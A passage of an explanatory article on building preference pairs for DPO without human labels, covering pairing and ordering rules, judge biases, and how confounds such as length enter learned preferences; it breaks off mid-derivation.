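# Building preference pairs without human labels, and the confounds that pairing choices introduce

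## What a preference pair is and how a model learns from it

A preference pair consists of a prompt (the text a user gives a language model) and two responses (texts the model writes back), one marked *chosen* and the other *rejected*. Developers use these pairs to fine-tune a model, which means adjusting its numerical parameters further after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns only to predict the next piece of text. Pretraining makes a model fluent but doesn't reliably make it answer the question, admit doubt or decline a dangerous request. For most behaviour of that sort, nobody can write down the one correct text to imitate, but judging which of two texts is better is often much easier.

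People originally chose the better response in each pair. Increasingly, developers use one rule to pick the better response and another to select which two responses to pair. Either rule can cause a model to learn things nobody intended.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) includes a preference pair for a prompt in which a user pastes a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris, and asks how relevant the example "A restaurant in Paris" is to it. The rejected response, from Meta's small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, says the example is highly relevant but puts the number of Paris restaurants at two in one line and three in the next. The chosen response is a revision by a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which keeps the outline and verdict and gives the right count throughout. The corrected count is the target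 difference, meaning the one the pair should teach. But the revision is also about a fifth longer, adds a percentage, drops a closing question to the user and praises Paris as a culinary capital, and the pair records only which response was chosen, not which difference it should teach.

### From comparisons to a loss

Training needs a formula that ties comparisons to numbers. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the gap between their rewards:

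P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns against reading too much into these probabilities, because real labels also reflect fatigue, ambiguity and disagreement about values. Zhao considers the model useful because it gives a simple loss (a number that training tries to make small).

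The older way to use the formula is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. They then sample pairs of responses from it and ask people to choose the better one in each pair. They use these choices to train a reward model, a network that scores a response to a prompt, so that chosen responses score higher than rejected ones. Finally, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to raise those scores. A penalty keeps the language model close to the reference model, a frozen copy of it from before this last step, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on.

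Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. They started from a known result: for any reward r, the model that does best under the penalty has the form

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to response y after prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives to it. The number β sets how heavily drift counts, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

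r(x, y) = β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO. For one pair, with chosen response y_c and rejected response y_r, it is

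loss = −log σ( β · { log[ π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ] − log[ π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ] } )

Each logarithm inside the braces is a log-ratio that measures how much more or less probable the response has become since training began. The quantity inside σ is the implicit reward margin. Training changes π to lower the average loss over all pairs, while π_ref stays fixed.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that DPO keeps two models in memory at once, while RLHF keeps four. It also reports that DPO tends to overfit its training pairs, including mislabeled ones, whereas a separate reward model can reduce the effect of some wrong labels, and that DPO performs worse than RLHF on prompts unlike those in training.

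### One pair worked through

Before the first update, π and π_ref are the same model, so both log-ratios and the margin are zero, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.693. Suppose that after some training the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2, which makes it about 7.4 times as probable as at the start, and the rejected response has a log-ratio of −1, which makes it about 0.37 times as probable. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is about 0.574, the loss is about 0.554.

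Other log-ratios give exactly the same loss:

| Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin (β = 0.1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.554 |
| +5 | +2 | 0.3 | 0.554 |
| −1 | −4 | 0.3 | 0.554 |

In the bottom row, the model has become less likely to write the chosen response, but the loss is no higher. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this happening in practice, in DPO runs where the probabilities of both responses fall and that of the rejected response falls further.

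So the loss depends only on a difference between the two responses, and the "chosen" response need not be good. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe a model whose answers usually deserve 9 out of 10. If it is trained on pairs in which an 8 beats a 6, raising the probability of the 8s may make it worse. This could happen in practice, since they estimate that models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the winning responses in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset.

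The more important consequence here is that the formula has no term for why the chosen text was preferred. Each update raises the log-probability of the whole chosen text and lowers that of the whole rejected text, with a larger weight when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round (0.5 at the start of the example, about 0.43 once the margin reaches 0.3). In the restaurant pair, this raises the probability of both the correct count and the remark about culinary capitals. Zhao gives a medical example in which a cautious answer beats a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The label alone doesn't show how much the rater valued caution, how much they minded brevity, or how they would have judged two long answers. Many pairs together can narrow this down, but only if the differences between chosen and rejected texts, such as caution and length, don't always occur together.

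### From human raters to machine-made pairs

Machine labelling is older than DPO. In 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model, called the judge, reads two responses and a written principle and picks the response that fits the principle better. Lambert calls it the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF. DPO followed in May 2023 and spread quickly once developers had worked out, over some months, that it needed unusually low learning rates. Zephyr-β used it in October 2023, and Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B later used it or a variant. In the November 2026 edition of his book, Lambert writes that most of the popular datasets for this kind of training now contain synthetic preferences, with a strong model rating the outputs of other models.

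Cost explains much of this. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent. Speed also matters, because with a model, a developer can try a new set of prompts without recruiting people or waiting for their answers.

The remaining reason is that people judge some things badly. A tired rater, or one without the expertise to follow a proof, adds noise, while a program can check the final answer every time. However, Lambert cites later studies in which the best mixture sent the hardest items to people and the rest to a machine, and he finds that human data has not been fully replaced. His rule of thumb is that human labels are high in noise and low in bias, and machine labels are the reverse. Replacing noise with bias is a problem for DPO because random mistakes partly cancel over thousands of pairs,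 while the model learns mistakes that consistently favor the same kind of response.

### Two decisions behind every pair

Building a preference dataset involves two separate choices. The *pairing rule* determines which two responses form a pair, and the *ordering rule* determines, in place of a person, which of the two is chosen. The mathematics of DPO also separates these steps. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) writes the training data as two draws, first a pair of responses from the reference model and then a label from the distribution of human preferences. Machine-made datasets often replace both draws with other procedures.

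The four datasets that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built on the same 32,000 prompts show how freely the two rules can vary. The last column gives the average overlap between the chosen and rejected responses, measured as the percentage of tokens (words or pieces of words) in either response that appear in both.

| Dataset | Pairing rule | Ordering rule | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy judge | Two responses from the model in training | A judge picks | 39% |
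| Off-policy judge | Responses from other models | A judge picks | 18% |
| Stronger preferred | One response from the model in training, one from a stronger model | The stronger model's response wins | 24% |
| Revision | One response from the model in training, plus a stronger model's rewrite of it | The rewrite wins | 43% |

Both datasets with a judge order their pairs in the same general way, but the overlap in one is less than half that in the other. The difference comes from which responses were paired, not from the labels, because overlap is the same whichever response is marked "chosen".

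A bad ordering rule mislabels pairs, as when a judge marks the longer answer as better although it contains an error, but a bad pairing rule can do harm even when every label is right. Lambert notes that two recent open models, SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3, trained on pairs in which Qwen 3 32B wrote the chosen responses and the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. Even if the larger model's response is better in every pair, the label also identifies the generator (the model that wrote the response), so the larger model's habits of phrasing and layout line up with "chosen" too.

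*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) provides some direct evidence that pairing choices matter. It compares pairs from the same two generators with pairs from a pool of models ordered by a judge, holding the prompts and the underlying difference in quality fixed. The training statistics of the two runs diverged substantially, which the paper attributes to extra systematic signals in the two-generator data. However, the ordering rule changed along with the pairing rule, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to pairing.

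### Spurious features and confounds

A *spurious feature* is a property of responses that the model should not learn to favor or avoid, but that may predict which response is chosen. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) defines it by contrast with core features, the properties that determine the preference. A *confound* is a spurious feature that does predict the chosen response in a given set of pairs, so training can reward it.

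Length is a common example. Suppose raters often pick a detailed answer over a terse one because the terse one leaves out a needed qualification. They want the qualification, but their choices also favour longer answers. If the longer response is chosen in 80 of 100 pairs, a model that learned only to favour longer text would rank 80 of them correctly. DPO would lower its loss by pushing the model towards longer text, and users would get padded answers.

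Whether a feature is a confound depends on the dataset. If the longer response wins exactly half the time, length alone does not predict the winner and is harmless in that respect. Length is also not always spurious, since someone who asks for a thorough explanation wants more text. A feature is spurious only if the model should be indifferent to it, so the builder first has to decide which features those are.

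### What "without human labels" means

Strictly, "without human labels" means that no person compared the two responses in the pair. Human judgement usually still influences the pair indirectly, though how much varies a good deal.

A reward model fitted to human choices is the closest alternative to ordinary labelling. It can rank a million new pairs that no person reads, but it extends the choices of earlier raters, including any bias they had towards long or confident answers. Logs of clicks or votes also record human choices, but from people who weren't labelling data and acted for their own reasons. Their clicks may reflect a headline or a position on the page more than the quality of the text. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset pairs replies to the same Reddit post and ranks them by readers' votes, but D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that two such replies aren't guaranteed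 to be especially comparable.

When a model judges the pairs, people write its instructions instead of choosing the labels. Rafailov and colleagues describe these labels as resting on weak human supervision in the form of a written rubric, and people also wrote the principles in Constitutional AI. The judge has usually had its own preference training, so earlier human choices also affect how it applies the rubric.

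Other rules choose the preferred response without using any opinion about the text. A program that runs code against tests applies a standard that someone set when writing the tests. A rule that always marks the larger model's response as preferred relies on people's general belief, based on other evidence, that the larger model gives better responses. The rule applies that belief to every prompt, including those on which the smaller model did better.

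## Rules that decide which response is better without asking a person

An ordering rule can compare two finished responses, or it can fix their order in advance by making one deliberately worse (or better). To compare the rules, suppose a user writes, "My doctor prescribed one tablet three times a day for ten days. How many do I need, and can I stop once I feel better?" A good response gives the number as 30 and tells the user to ask the doctor before stopping early. A program could check the number but not the advice.

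### Scoring finished responses

The simplest rule is to sample several responses from the model in training, have a second model judge each one with a score, and mark a high scorer as chosen and a low scorer as rejected. For the tablet prompt, the judge might give 9 out of 10 to the full answer, 7 to one that gives 30 and ignores the second question, 4 to one that gives 30 but says to stop whenever, and 2 to one that adds three and ten to get 13. Pairing the best with the worst would mean training on the 9 and the 2. Their order is right if the judge can distinguish those two responses by quality.

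At least five technical reports published between November 2025 and October 2026 describe building some or all of their preference pairs without asking a person which response is better. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese models, describes a typical method. The developers sample four responses per prompt, score them with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and pair the highest with the lowest. They keep a helpfulness pair only if the best response scores above 6 and beats the worst by at least 2 points. Others use a reward model to score responses. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes one trained in-house to rank writing samples, and *Ministral 3* (2026) describes one that scores new responses during training.

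Minimum score gaps like LLM-jp-4's make sense because scorers do badly at comparing responses of similar quality. Using a model to judge responses goes back to Constitutional AI and is usually called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt this method with a small judge, Meta's LLaMA-7B. In one example, a user wants to insult someone publicly, and both sampled responses help. The judge still gave one of them a 58% chance of being better, a wider margin than for more than half of the pairs in the dataset.

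A preference model trained on the judge's labels agreed with 35.6% of human choices about harmlessness, when coin flips would have agreed with half. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the figure was 45.7%. Agreement as low as 35.6% means the labels tended to favor the response people considered more harmful. Anthropic had already reported that the method seemed to need a judge of well over ten billion parameters and worked examples in its prompt, so these results mainly apply to weak judges.

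Stronger judges have the same problem to a lesser degree. *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2025) asked GPT-4 to judge each pair ten times. On average, 84% of GPT-4's answers matched its majority verdict when a person and a small model had agreed on the better response, compared with 66% when they had disagreed. The lowest possible figure is 50%.

A *self-rewarding* model, proposed by Weizhe Yuan and colleagues in 2024, writes the candidate responses and scores them itself. The trained model then writes and scores the next batch. This saves the cost of an outside judge but removes an independent check on the scores. In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) warn of a feedback loop in which an imperfectly aligned model propagates its own biases. If the model scores a padded answer to the tablet question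 as thorough, the next version will pad more and will probably still score padding highly.

### What judges favour besides quality

Position bias is the easiest judge bias to measure. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct on response pairs with known human ratings, showing it each pair in both orders. It picked the better response 65.5% of the time on average, but did so in both orders for only 56.5% of pairs. The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes doing this and calling it a tie when the verdicts conflict.

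NVIDIA's documentation page *Generate Preference Data for DPO* describes a pipeline in which one model writes two answers and then judges them. It writes the first at a high temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, and the second at a low one. The template always shows the judge the high-temperature answer first. If the judge tends to favour the first answer it sees, that bias will tilt the dataset towards high-temperature text.

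Swapping the order of the two responses does not correct a judge's bias toward length. Lee and colleagues say it is well established that language-model judges tend to favour overlong text, and this bias carries over to models trained on the judges' verdicts. When D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own responses ranked by GPT-4 Turbo, its answers grew by 341 characters on average.

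Recent recipes differ in how they handle length. LLM-jp-4's developers discard any pair in which one response has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. This limits the size of the difference but not its direction, so the chosen response could still be somewhat longer in most pairs. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which used Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge and no human labels, requires the chosen response to have a longer final answer than the rejected one, and substitutes the next-best candidate if the top-ranked one fails this test. Length therefore predicts the label in every pair. This may be intentional, but a model trained on these pairs can't learn from them that a shorter answer can be better.

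Judges may also favour headings and bullet points, or text from their own family of models. Family bias should matter little when one model wrote every candidate, because all the candidates are then equally close to the judge's family, but it matters more when candidates come from different sources. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of small models from Liquid AI, describes a jury of language models that scores the model's own samples together with reference responses from existing datasets. A jury can reduce the effect of one judge's bias, but not of a bias that all the judges share. Liquid AI breaks ties in favour of the model's own sample to keep the data close to what the model writes.

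For its reasoning models, the Ministral team removes the written reasoning from each response before the reward model scores it. This prevents long or showy reasoning from raising the score, but it also means that a response with bad reasoning can still score well if its final answer reads well.

### Changing the instruction behind one response

Instead of asking which response is better, a developer can arrange for one to be worse. Wang and colleagues do it by changing the question. Applied to the tablet prompt, their procedure goes like this:

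1. A model answers the user's prompt as usual. This is the chosen response.
2. The model writes a related but different instruction, such as "I take one tablet three times a day. What should I do if I miss one?"
3. It answers the new instruction as well as it can.
4. That answer goes under the original prompt as the rejected response.

The ranking is right if a good answer to the altered question is a bad answer to the original one. If the alteration is too slight, for example if step 2 only rewords the question about stopping early, the "rejected" response may be as good as the chosen one, or better.

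The method is attractive because one model writes both responses as well as it can, so they should be similar in fluency and polish. But they differ in relevance, so a model could sort most such pairs by checking whether the response addresses the question, without needing to recognize that 13 tablets is wrong.

Wang and colleagues used these pairs to train a judge rather than a chat model. Starting from about 20,000 reasoning prompts, they fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on written judgements that agreed with the built-in order. Mixtral wrote the judgements for the first round, and the Llama model wrote them in later rounds. On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known better side, one round of training raised the model's score from 75.4 to 83.8. When they instead replaced steps 2 and 3 with a direct request for a bad answer, the score was 80.7, perhaps because deliberately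 bad answers are easier to spot. After five rounds the altered-instruction judge reached 88.3, while the same procedure with human-labelled pairs peaked at 87.0.

The judge's score rose most in the benchmark's harder conversation category, from 58.9 to 84.2. Its safety score rose from 69.2 to 91.5, while its score in the easy conversation category fell from 97.6 to 96.6. The judge therefore learned something useful for difficult cases, but it's unclear from the scores how much of the improvement came from judging relevance better.

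RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation) uses the same question for both responses but adds opposite instructions. For the tablet prompt, the model would answer once with "(helpful response)" inserted just before its reply and once with "(unhelpful response)". The first output is labeled chosen and the second rejected, and neither is scored. Training then uses the prompt without the insertions.

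The rule assumes that the model follows both instructions and that the two prompts differ only in those instructions. Any other difference between the prompts would probably also make the responses differ, so Yang and colleagues advise wording the prompts as similarly as possible, ideally changing only one word. They think this often matters more than making the contrast strong.

When LLaMA-7B generated the data, human raters preferred a model trained on RLCD pairs to one trained on RLAIF pairs on harmlessness, helpfulness and story outlines. With LLaMA-30B, the advantage nearly disappeared. The most informative test kept the RLCD responses but had a judge relabel them. At 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the original labels in 86% of harmlessness comparisons. At 30 billion, that fell to 55%, and on story outlines GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the judge's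 labels 64% to 36%. The small model could write a good and a bad answer on request but, unlike the larger one, couldn't reliably tell which was which afterwards. This may partly explain why scoring is so common now that judges are strong.

Labeling responses by the prompts that produced them can fail when the model doesn't follow its prompt. A model told to be unhelpful about tablets might refuse to answer, or it might give the right number. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that models misread instructions and that sampling is random, so the "positive" response is not guaranteed to be better. It therefore has the model score the pair as well.

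When the model does obey, the two responses can differ in more than quality. In Yang and colleagues' insult example, the rejected response is exaggeratedly bad, urging the user on while remarking that there is no justification for the claim. A model can learn to avoid that tone without learning much about ordinary harm. It can also learn to write longer responses. Asked what Thomas Edison invented, the untrained LLaMA-7B answered "An alkaline battery." The RLCD-trained one wrote about 130 words and repeatedly returned to the light bulb.

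Some current recipes still use hidden instructions. For the chosen responses in safety data, the Index developers compared human-written refusals with refusals that the model itself wrote under a system prompt (a standing instruction outside the user's message). They adopted the model's own. The rejected response was the model's ordinary answer in both schemes. With self-written refusals, the model therefore wrote both responses in the pair, so it can't lower the loss by learning to sound like the human refusal-writers.

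A hidden prompt doesn't have to be about quality. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) studies how models pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. In one of its datasets, a model answers 125,000 Stack Exchange questions twice, once with a hidden prompt about owls and once with an empty prompt, and the owl-prompted answer is always labeled as chosen. The label therefore shows only which prompt produced the answer. The same is true of RLCD labels, so they are useful only to the extent that the word "helpful" in the hidden prompt makes the response more helpful.

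### Changing the response itself

A developer can also make a pair by editing a single response, either damaging a good one to produce the rejected side or improving a weak one to produce the chosen side.

Corbeil, Dada and colleagues (2025), in *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data*, planted errors to train MediPhi, a small medical model. They took high-quality examples from a synthetic dataset and gave GPT-4o the instruction, the input and the good output, along with one error type drawn at random from twelve:

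- **Content:** factual inaccuracy, logical flaws, misinterpretation, simplistic reasoning, partial correctness, ambiguity
- **Amount of detail:** over-verbosity, brevity, unbalanced detail
- **Form:** stylistic issues, grammatical errors, spelling errors

The model was prompted to write a response "marginally worse than the good output" that would still seem reasonable at first glance. This produced 130,852 pairs. For the tablet question, the worse response might contain a factual error, such as 20 instead of 30, and leave the advice about the doctor unchanged.

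The order is right if the original answer was correct and the change made it worse, but neither is certain. GPT-4o wrote the originals too, so some may be wrong, and an "error" planted in a wrong answer could correct it. The "brevity" change could also improve an answer that was too long.

Mixing error types is a sensible guard against confounds. Over-verbosity makes the rejected response longer and brevity makes it shorter, so length should predict the label less well than with either type alone. But the planted errors may not be the ones MediPhi makes. If it never misspells words, it learns nothing it needs from pairs that differ by a misspelling, and it can score well on them by spotting signs of tampering. It is unclear how much the pairs helped, because the reported average gain of 18.9% also includes the effect of ordinary fine-tuning on example answers.

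Contrastive revision, or CLAIR, works in the other direction. A stronger model lightly revises a response, and the revision becomes the chosen response. This method produced the restaurant pair in the previous section. With the tablet prompt, the reviser would take a response that gives 30 but forgets the second question and add a sentence about asking the doctor. The order is right if the revision improves the text, which is likely but not guaranteed, because a reviser can change a right answer to a wrong one or add a false detail. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues asked their reviser to improve clarity, correctness and engagement, and the request for engagement may explain the remark about Paris as a culinary capital.

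Whether revised pairs beat judge-ordered pairs of the model's own responses depended on the loss function. APO-zero, a loss introduced alongside the revision method, explicitly raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. With it, revised pairs raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of hard questions with known answers, by up to 7.65 points, against 4.65 for judged pairs. With plain DPO, revised pairs added up to 0.55 points and judged pairs 4.00, though the two gains were about equal on a later version of the benchmark. DPO on revised pairs also made answers 966 characters longer, nearly three times the increase from judged pairs.

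A light edit doesn't by itself remove the length confound. A reviser asked to improve a text tends to add to it, and if most revisions are longer, length correlates with the label even though the two responses share most of their words. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest instructing the reviser not to increase length. The reviser's style also correlates with the label.

Revision is still used, often after scoring. For LFM2, the jury picks the best and worst responses, and CLAIR then revises the chosen ones in the instruction-following data. *Jais 2* (2026) describes Arabic-centred models whose output goes to a frontier model, which criticises it and supplies the preferred response. Training used more than 200,000 pairs in all. The report doesn't require the new response to stay close to the old one, so these pairs could differ in far more than the fault the critic found.

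### Agreement among samples

When answers are short enough to compare, a majority rule can choose between responses. For example, of sixteen responses sampled for the tablet question, eleven might answer 30, three 13 and two 10. The rule marks a response that answers 30 as chosen and one with a rare answer as rejected. It needs no judge or answer key, but it relies on the most common answer usually being right.

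On school mathematics, the answer a model gives most often can usually stand in for the correct one when ranking responses. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024) compared training on pairs ranked by majority vote with training on pairs ranked by the true answers. After two rounds, the model trained on majority votes scored within one percentage point of the other on both GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Across the paper's datasets, the share of votes an answer received had a correlation of 0.8 with accuracy. But only about a quarter of the MATH training problems produced a clear majority at first, so the remaining pairs came disproportionately from problems the model could already solve. The method added newly generated problems to make up for the shortfall.

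When a model's most common answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the majority vote less likely to be right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. A single sample is right with probability 0.4. A majority vote of nine is right only if at least five samples are, which has a probability of about 0.27, and this probability keeps falling as the number of samples grows. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting hurt small models on most of the hard science problems it tested. Neither the level of agreement nor the model's word-by-word uncertainty predicted which problems to vote on. The study covered answering questions, not training, but a preference dataset built from votes with a wrong majority would mark the wrong answer as chosen, and DPO would then make that answer even more likely.

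Popularity is confounded with quality. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes the problem for a model that arbitrates between several lines of reasoning and can see how many agents support each. If support and correctness go together in the training pairs, the arbitrator can learn to count supporters instead of weighing evidence. The paper addresses this by training on cases where the evidence has been verified, which separates validity from support. In ordinary pairs the model sees no vote count, but training still pushes it towards the answers it already gave most often.

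Voting on the number also leaves the rest of the response unchecked. The chosen response could give 30 tablets as the answer and still tell the user to stop taking them whenever they like.

### Checking against a known answer

Responses can also be ranked by checking them against something external, such as an answer key, a proof checker or a set of tests for code, instead of by taking a vote. The ranking is right only about what the check covers. A program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input, and an answer about how many tablets to take can give the right number along with dangerous advice.

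For factual questions, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) uses a baseline that takes the dataset's own answer as the chosen response and the most frequent wrong answer among sixteen samples from the model as the rejected one. This wrong answer is a good choice because it is the mistake the model makes most often. But the chosen text comes from the dataset and the rejected text from the model, so any difference in wording or layout between the two sources also predicts the label. Sampling both responses from the model and sorting them by the answer key avoids this confound.

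Wang and colleagues trained their judge on pairs of this better-matched kind, built from GSM8K. Its score on RewardBench's reasoning category rose from 78.5 to 83.0, and its safety score also rose, but its score on the harder conversation category stayed at 58.8. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), which builds both majority-ordered and key-ordered pairs for questions about images, raises a different concern, that the answer key may depend on distinctions the model can't yet make reliably.

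### Stretching a small set of labels

The remaining rules use some labelled pairs to label more. Tao and Li took Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of about 100,000 human-labelled pairs and hid the labels on half of it. They trained a small model, OPT-125M, on the labelled half with DPO. In each unlabelled pair, they marked the response with the higher log-ratio under this model as chosen. Then they trained bigger models on the new labels.

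The larger models trained on the small model's labels did as well as those trained on the human labels that Tao and Li had hidden. Scored by a separate reward model, the 1.3-billion-parameter student got 4.84 with the small model's labels, 4.63 with human labels and 4.52 with GPT-4's. The 13-billion-parameter student got 6.91 with the small model's labels and 6.69 with human labels. When GPT-4 compared outputs directly on 100 prompts, the two sets of labels performed about equally. The evidence that the small model's labels match human labels therefore looks solid on this dataset, but the claim that they are better depends mostly on the reward model's scores.

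The small model agreed with the human label on only 60.6% of pairs. Tao and Li attribute this to the quality of the human labels. Where the two disagreed, the reward model scored the small model's choice higher 44.3% of the time. Most disagreements were over responses of similar quality, where a wrong label does little harm.

They also trained a student only on pairs where the small model disagreed with the human, and it still improved by 1.79 over the untrained model. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they fine-tuned each student on the chosen responses before DPO, and imitating almost any assistant's replies should help a model that has had only pretraining. The method also still depends on human labels. The labeller learned from tens of thousands of them and, like any model fitted to human choices, can pass on the raters' biases. On the tablet question, it might favour whichever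 answer sounds more confident.

Lee and colleagues' semi-supervised method, SSPO, needs far fewer labels and doesn't need the extra responses to come in pairs. It gives each response a reward equal to its average log-probability per token, times a constant, so that length alone doesn't lower the reward. From the labelled pairs it estimates how rewards are distributed among winning and losing responses, then picks the threshold δ that minimises the expected share of mistakes:

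R(δ) = P(win) · P(r ≤ δ | win) + P(lose) · P(r > δ | lose)

The first term counts winners below the threshold δ, and the second counts losers above it. An unlabelled response above δ gets the *pseudo-label* "winning", as if it had beaten an imaginary response exactly at the threshold, and one below δ gets "losing". A stand-alone answer to the tablet question would be labelled this way. Training relies mainly on the real labels at first and gradually shifts to the pseudo-labels.

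Mistral-7B-Instruct, trained with SSPO on 611 labelled pairs (1% of UltraFeedback) and about 20,800 unlabelled responses, reached a length-corrected win rate of 26.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's responses with those of a reference model. The best competing method reached 18.2% with the same labels and 19.1% with ten times as many. But on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SSPO's advantage with 1% of the labels was negligible, at about 15% against 14.9%. UltraFeedback's labels also came from a language-model judge, so calling them "human" feedback is partly inaccurate.

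The rule depends on the model having already learned from the labelled pairs to separate good responses from bad. If it learned something else, the pseudo-labels spread that instead. In a toy experiment in the same paper, the "prompt" was ten random words and the preferred response was the shortest of them. With ten labelled pairs and 1,000 unlabelled samples, SSPO reached 84% accuracy, while the best competing method reached 76%. Lee and colleagues meant this as a check that the method works, and it does. But the preference it amplified was purely about length, and the method cannot distinguish a length preference someone wants from one that got into the labels by accident.

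Lee and colleagues' case study suggests the same thing. When asked how to sew on a button, the SSPO model answered with a list of supplies and numbered steps, a format they trace to a pseudo-labelled response in the unlabelled data. This format probably improves sewing instructions. But the tablet question needs only two sentences, and a model that has learned that winning responses are numbered guides might answer it with nine steps.

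In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) create new preference pairs without generating text. Their method, LENS, turns labelled responses into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text inside a model), adds small random changes, and trains a reward model on the results. They prove that the new pairs keep the original preference order up to a bounded error. Because the new embeddings stay close to the originals, there is little reason to expect the method to remove a confound in the original pairs.

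| Ordering rule | The order is right if | Likely confound |
|---|---|---|
| Score by judge or reward model | The scorer can tell the two responses apart on quality | Length, format, position, the judge's own style |
| Altered instruction | The new question needs a different answer | Relevance to the topic |
| Opposite instructions | The model obeys both | Obedience to the hidden prompt, tone, length |
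| Planted error | The original was right and the edit makes it worse | Signs of tampering |
| Revision | The reviser improves the text | Added length, the reviser's style |
| Majority answer | The commonest answer is correct | Popularity with the model |
| Known answer or test | The check covers what matters | Source of the text, if the key itself is the chosen response |
| Small labeller or pseudo-labels | The labelled pairs teach quality | Whatever else those pairs favour |

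## How a feature nobody meant to teach enters the learned preference

Each ordering rule can leave some feature, such as length, layout or a generator's phrasing, more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones. How much DPO learns to favour that feature depends on how often the response with more of it is chosen and on how the feature varies with quality. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, derive a formula for this effect. The formula holds only for a simplified model, but it can be worked out by hand, and it helps explain how a dataset can teach an unwanted feature even when every label is right.

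### A model simple enough to solve

In place of a language model, Moya and colleagues study one that scores each response by a weighted sum. A list of numbers, φ(x, y), describes the response y to the prompt x. For the question about tablets, the numbers might record whether the response gives 30, whether it mentions the doctor, how many words it has and whether it uses numbered steps. The probability of the response is

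π(y|x) = exp( θ · φ(x, y) ) / Z(x)

where θ holds one weight per feature, the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results, and Z(x) again makes the probabilities sum to one. This is a *log-linear policy*, since the logarithm of the probability is a linear function of the features. The reference model has the same form. Training can change the weights but not the features.

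Let w be the change in the weights since training began, and let d be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. Z(x) cancels, as it did in the derivation of DPO, and the implicit reward margin becomes β(w · d). DPO is then logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. A linear reward model fits the same formula with β set to 1, so the results below also apply to the reward-modeling stage of RLHF.

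Moya and colleagues divide the features into spurious and causal (their name here for the core features described earlier). They assume that changing a response's spurious features while holding its causal features fixed would leave people's preferences unchanged. Real annotators may still favour longer answers, so the assumption mainly specifies what the trained model should ignore.

They also assume that margins are small enough for a straight line to approximate the logistic curve, σ(t) ≈ 1/2 + t/4. The error is below 0.02 for margins up to 1 and below 0.12 for margins up to 2. The pair worked through earlier, with log-ratios of +2 and −1 and β = 0.1, had a margin of 0.3, well within that range.

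### The first step and the equilibrium

Training lowers the loss by moving the weights against its gradient, which is the direction of steepest increase. For one pair, the gradient is

−β · ( 1 − σ(β w · d) ) · d

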